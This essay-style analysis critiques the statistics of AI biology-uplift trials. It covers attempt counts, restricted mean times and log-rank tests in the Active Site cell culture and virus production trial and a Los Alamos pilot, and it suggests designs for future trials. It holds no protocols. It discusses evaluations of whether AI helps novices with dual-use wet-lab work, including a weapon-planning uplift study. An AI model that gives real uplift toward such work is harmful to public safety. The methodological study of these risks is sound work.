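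### What the attempt counts cover

The median number of attempts in cell culture was 4 in the internet arm and 3 in the LLM arm. Hong and colleagues conclude that the LLM arm succeeded with fewer attempts, and Active Site repeats this conclusion in its summary. But Hong and colleagues don't define an attempt, and they report no P-values or confidence intervals for these counts.

It also isn't clear whose attempts the medians cover. The heading, "Median Number of Attempts to Succeed per Task", suggests that they cover only people who succeeded, but the RNA quantification results don't fit that reading. Five people in the internet arm and eight in the LLM arm succeeded at that task, and all 13 were in the per-protocol set of people who attended nearly every session. If the medians covered only people who succeeded, the spread around them would be the same whether the analysis used everyone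 randomized or only the per-protocol set. The reported spread, presumably the interquartile range, differs between the two.

| Task and arm | Successes, everyone | Successes, per-protocol | Spread, everyone | Spread, per-protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, internet | 14 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Cloning, LLM | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Virus production, internet | 9 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| RNA quantification, internet | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
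| RNA quantification, LLM | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 |

In four of these five rows, the same people succeeded in both sets, but the spread changed. The simplest explanation is that the counts include people who tried and failed, though an error in the table is also possible. Restricting the counts to people who reached a task's easier intermediate milestone wouldn't resolve the discrepancy, because in RNA quantification the same people reached that milestone in both sets.

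If participants who failed are included, an arm's median number of attempts could fall because its members became more skillful or because they became discouraged and gave up. Someone who gives up after one bad sample has fewer attempts than someone who submits three good samples and finishes. Discouragement is an unlikely explanation in cell culture, since more of the LLM arm succeeded. But a median over everyone who tried can't establish that the LLM arm needed "fewer attempts to succeed".

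An attempt is probably one submitted sample, since Hong and colleagues scored outcomes that way. If so, success in cell culture took at least three attempts, because each of the three passages needs its own sample. The LLM arm's median was three, so at least 15 or so of its 53 successful participants must have passed without a failed sample. Some of them may still have lost cultures and discarded them without submitting a sample, and the counts don't include those losses.

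Pipetting shows the largest gap in attempts between the arms, 8 against 5, but median time to success differs by only about a day. A pipetting attempt does not involve growing cells, so three extra attempts take far less time than they would in cell culture. About 80% of people in both arms eventually passed.

### Why two analyses of pipetting disagree

For pipetting, the log-rank test gives a one-sided P = 0.016, while the comparison of restricted means gives a two-sided P = 0.36. Converting the log-rank value to two-sided raises it to about 0.03, which still leaves a large gap.

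Most of the rest comes from the length of the horizon. Typical participants passed within two or three days, but the restricted mean covers 53 days and counts all 53 for anyone who never passed. That applied to 17 people in the internet arm and 14 in the LLM arm. Ignoring dropout, they account for about 11.9 of the internet arm's 14.5 days and 9.7 of the LLM arm's 11.3. Each one adds 0.7 days to an arm's average, so two people passing or failing by chance can change the average more than a one-day difference in speed among everyone else.

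The log-rank test doesn't have this problem, because it only compares who passed on each day with who was still trying. A lead in the first week counts in full, and later weeks add little because hardly anyone passes in them. The test therefore detected a small, early and fairly consistent lead that the restricted mean was too noisy to show.

*Beyond Fixed Restriction Time* (Sun, Schaubel and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) describes the choice of horizon as a general difficulty with restricted means. Here, ten days would have been a more sensible horizon than 53, because a person who never passed would have added only 0.13 days to her arm's average. Ten days also has a practical justification, since staff then let people start the next tasks whether or not they had passed. Later successes in pipetting depended partly on whether people chose to return to it. However, an analyst who picked the ten-day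 horizon after seeing the curves would be picking the one that favored AI.

LLMs probably helped people learn to pipette about a day sooner. Even if the difference holds up, it matters little in an eight-week project.

### Tasks that few people finished

The restricted means for the core sequence, 51.93 and 52.04 days, are a poor measure of speed because so few people completed it. If all four people who completed it in the LLM arm had finished two weeks sooner, that arm's restricted mean would have fallen by only 4/77 × 14, or 0.7 days, and the difference between the arms would still have been well inside the published confidence interval.

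In virus production, the LLM arm's restricted mean was 1.4 days shorter. The same calculation as for cell culture shows that participants who succeeded did so around day 19 on average in both arms, so nearly all of the difference comes from the LLM arm having 14 successes instead of 9. In cloning, participants who succeeded did so around day 30 on average in both arms. The LLM arm's restricted mean was slightly longer because two fewer people succeeded.

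The cloning results also show that an earlier milestone can mislead. Participants in the LLM arm requested materials sooner, but they did not request the correct materials any sooner. If the trial had measured progress by the first request, AI would have seemed to speed up cloning, although it mostly led people to start lab work sooner with plans that were no better. This fits the later finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments.

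Hong and colleagues also say that LLMs "accelerated progression through procedural steps", based on the furthest step each person reached by the end of the trial. The LLM arm had more people at 21 of the 22 steps, and a statistical model gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that LLM access helped people get further. This is evidence that people made more progress, but it doesn't show that they progressed faster, because the analysis doesn't use the date on which anyone reached a step. The 22 comparisons also overlap heavily. Someone who completes a task is counted at every step before it, so if more people in one arm get started, that arm will tend to lead at the later steps too.

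### How far to trust the cell culture result

Hong and colleagues planned time to success as an exploratory outcome. They registered the analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, so they couldn't have designed it around the difference between arms. In describing the planned analysis, they mention Kaplan–Meier curves and restricted means but no log-rank test, which is a reason to give the restricted mean more weight.

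The paper makes six comparisons of restricted means and doesn't adjust for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one P-value of 0.02 or less would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower. An effect was also most likely to show up in cell culture, because it was the core task with by far the most successes. I expect a repeat of the trial would find a difference in the same direction, but perhaps a smaller one.

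In the other cell culture results, the LLM arm had a higher success rate and an earlier median time to success, and the log-rank test also favored it. These results are not independent, because they all come from the same 95 successes.

Participants also worked on several tasks at once and chose how to divide their time. If people in the LLM arm spent more of their sessions on cell culture, they could have finished it sooner without being any better at it. The paper reports success at each task but not the hours each person spent on it.

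The arms also occupied separate spaces, which Hong and colleagues mention only when explaining how they allocated places. Keeping the arms apart stops people from sharing advice between them, but it also means that a problem in one space affects only one arm. A contaminated incubator or a long queue for a microscope could delay many cultures at once and look like an effect of AI. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened. In a future trial, staff could reduce the risk by swapping the arms' spaces halfway through or logging equipment faults in each space.

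GPT-5 became available in session 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 in session 35, about 38 and 49 calendar days into the trial. These models can't explain the LLM arm's early lead in cell culture, because half of the arm had succeeded by day 31, a week before GPT-5 was available. They may have helped some of the later successes. They matter more for RNA quantification, where GPT-5 was available for about two thirds of the time the task was open.

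Participants' impressions don't match the measured times. Hong and colleagues asked them in weeks 2 and 8 about their chance of success, their speed and the number of attempts they would need. Over that period, people with LLMs came to think the models helped them less, while those without LLMs came to think the models would have helped more. Asking participants how much time AI saved them could easily have given a different answer from recording when they succeeded.

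### The Los Alamos pilot, person by person

The ten participants in the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues were employees of the laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. They put the plasmid into bacteria on the first day, grew a colony and switched on production of the protein on the second, and prepared a sample for testing on the third and last. Overnight growth was the main sign of whether a day's work had succeeded.

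The paper gives no dates or completion times, but it lists each person's result for each day. Counting the days of work, including failed ones, gives a rough time to success.

| Person | First attempt | Second attempt | Days of work to finish | Protein confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet 1 | Failed on day 2 | Restarted at day 2, finished | 4 | Yes |
| Internet 2 | Failed on day 2 | Restarted at day 2, failed | Did not finish | Not tested |
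| Internet 3 | Failed on day 2 | Failed on day 2 | Did not finish | Not tested |
| Internet 4 | Finished | None | 3 | Yes |
| Internet 5 | Failed on day 1 | Finished | 4 | No |
| AI 6 | Failed on day 2 | Finished | 5 | Yes |
| AI 7 | Finished | None | 3 | Yes |
| AI 8 | Failed on day 2 | Failed on day 2 | Did not finish | Not tested |
| AI 9 | Finished | None | 3 | No |
| AI 10 | Finished | None | 3 | Yes |

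The paper's text mentions one more success on the second attempt in the internet arm, but its table lists two, and two are needed to reach the reported total of three out of five.

The last column matters because Romero-Severson and colleagues define success as detecting the protein by mass spectrometry, a method that identifies molecules by their mass. One person in each arm completed all three days but had no detectable protein, so two of five people in the internet arm and three of five in the AI arm succeeded. On the first attempt alone, one person in the internet arm and two in the AI arm succeeded. The gap between the arms is therefore 20 percentage points both on the first attempt and overall. If completing the three days counts as success, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20.

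Two full attempts take six days of work. If each person who didn't finish counts as six days, the average is 4.6 days in the internet arm and 4.0 in the AI arm. If only confirmed protein counts as success, the averages are 5.0 and 4.6. If one person in the AI arm had failed instead of finishing in three days, that arm's average would have been 0.6 days higher, a change at least as large as either difference between the arms.

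Tests of the success rates are no more informative. On the first attempt, there were three completions in the AI arm and one in the other arm. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favorable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, the arms would have to differ by at least four completions to reach a one-sided P-value below 0.05.

The second attempts are also hard to interpret as a measure of AI help. An expert gave guidance between attempts and offered help during the task to anyone who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the arms. Two people kept their day-one bacteria and restarted at day 2, so their second attempt took two days of work instead of three.

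A daily readout also misses small differences in speed. If participants spent an extra hour reading o1's long answers but still started their overnight culture before leaving, the delay would not change any result in the table.

In the pilot, eight of the nine failures were on day 2, and nobody who reached day 3 failed it. Designers of a larger trial could therefore expect day 2 to determine most people's completion times, and could record that step in more detail.

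Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly argue from their experience that uplift studies should describe how people succeed and fail at each stage instead of aiming for statistical significance. They recommend dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, even people who failed the previous one. This would suit a time endpoint, because each segment could be timed separately and the arms wouldn't differ in who was allowed to start. I find their case against formal tests less convincing, because it is about what can be learned from ten people. The cell culture result suggests that a trial with 150 people can give a rough estimate of an effect on time.

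Such descriptions can reveal, for example, delays caused by confidently wrong advice. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, points out that such errors can waste hours. A trial that recorded only completion dates would include those hours in the total without showing what caused them.

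### Other trials and how they treat time

No other public laboratory trial since February 2026 appears to have reported novices' times to success. The closest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and it covers whether people can do the work but not how long they take. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that AI-generated protocols have proved feasible in a wet lab. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that, according to the institute's internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI.

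Studies without laboratory work usually treat time as a limit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists only one such trial, which Anthropic described in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude, and graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and completed computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

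A trial with a fixed time limit shows what people can achieve by the deadline, but not whether AI gets them there sooner. If both arms use all the available time, a higher score in the AI arm could mean that AI helped people work faster or that it let them do things they never could have done without it. Researchers could learn more with little extra work by saving timestamped drafts and grading them afterwards. This works well for computer-based tasks, because staff don't have to wait for cells to grow or an assay to finish to know what a participant had done by a given hour.

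Laboratory trials are rare partly because they are slow to organize. METR says the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. In the same post, METR proposes running such trials about every six months. For periods when policymakers need constant evidence, it also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

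A continuous trial would make it easier to see which model helped whom, provided each participant kept the same models throughout. But it would complicate the time analysis, because participants would start on different dates. At any given moment, the latest recruits would have had less time to succeed, and the analyst would have to censor them at the time they had spent in the trial. The trial would also need to keep recruiting for the internet arm. Otherwise, a difference between this year's AI users and last year's internet users could come from better equipment, more experienced staff or a different group of volunteers.
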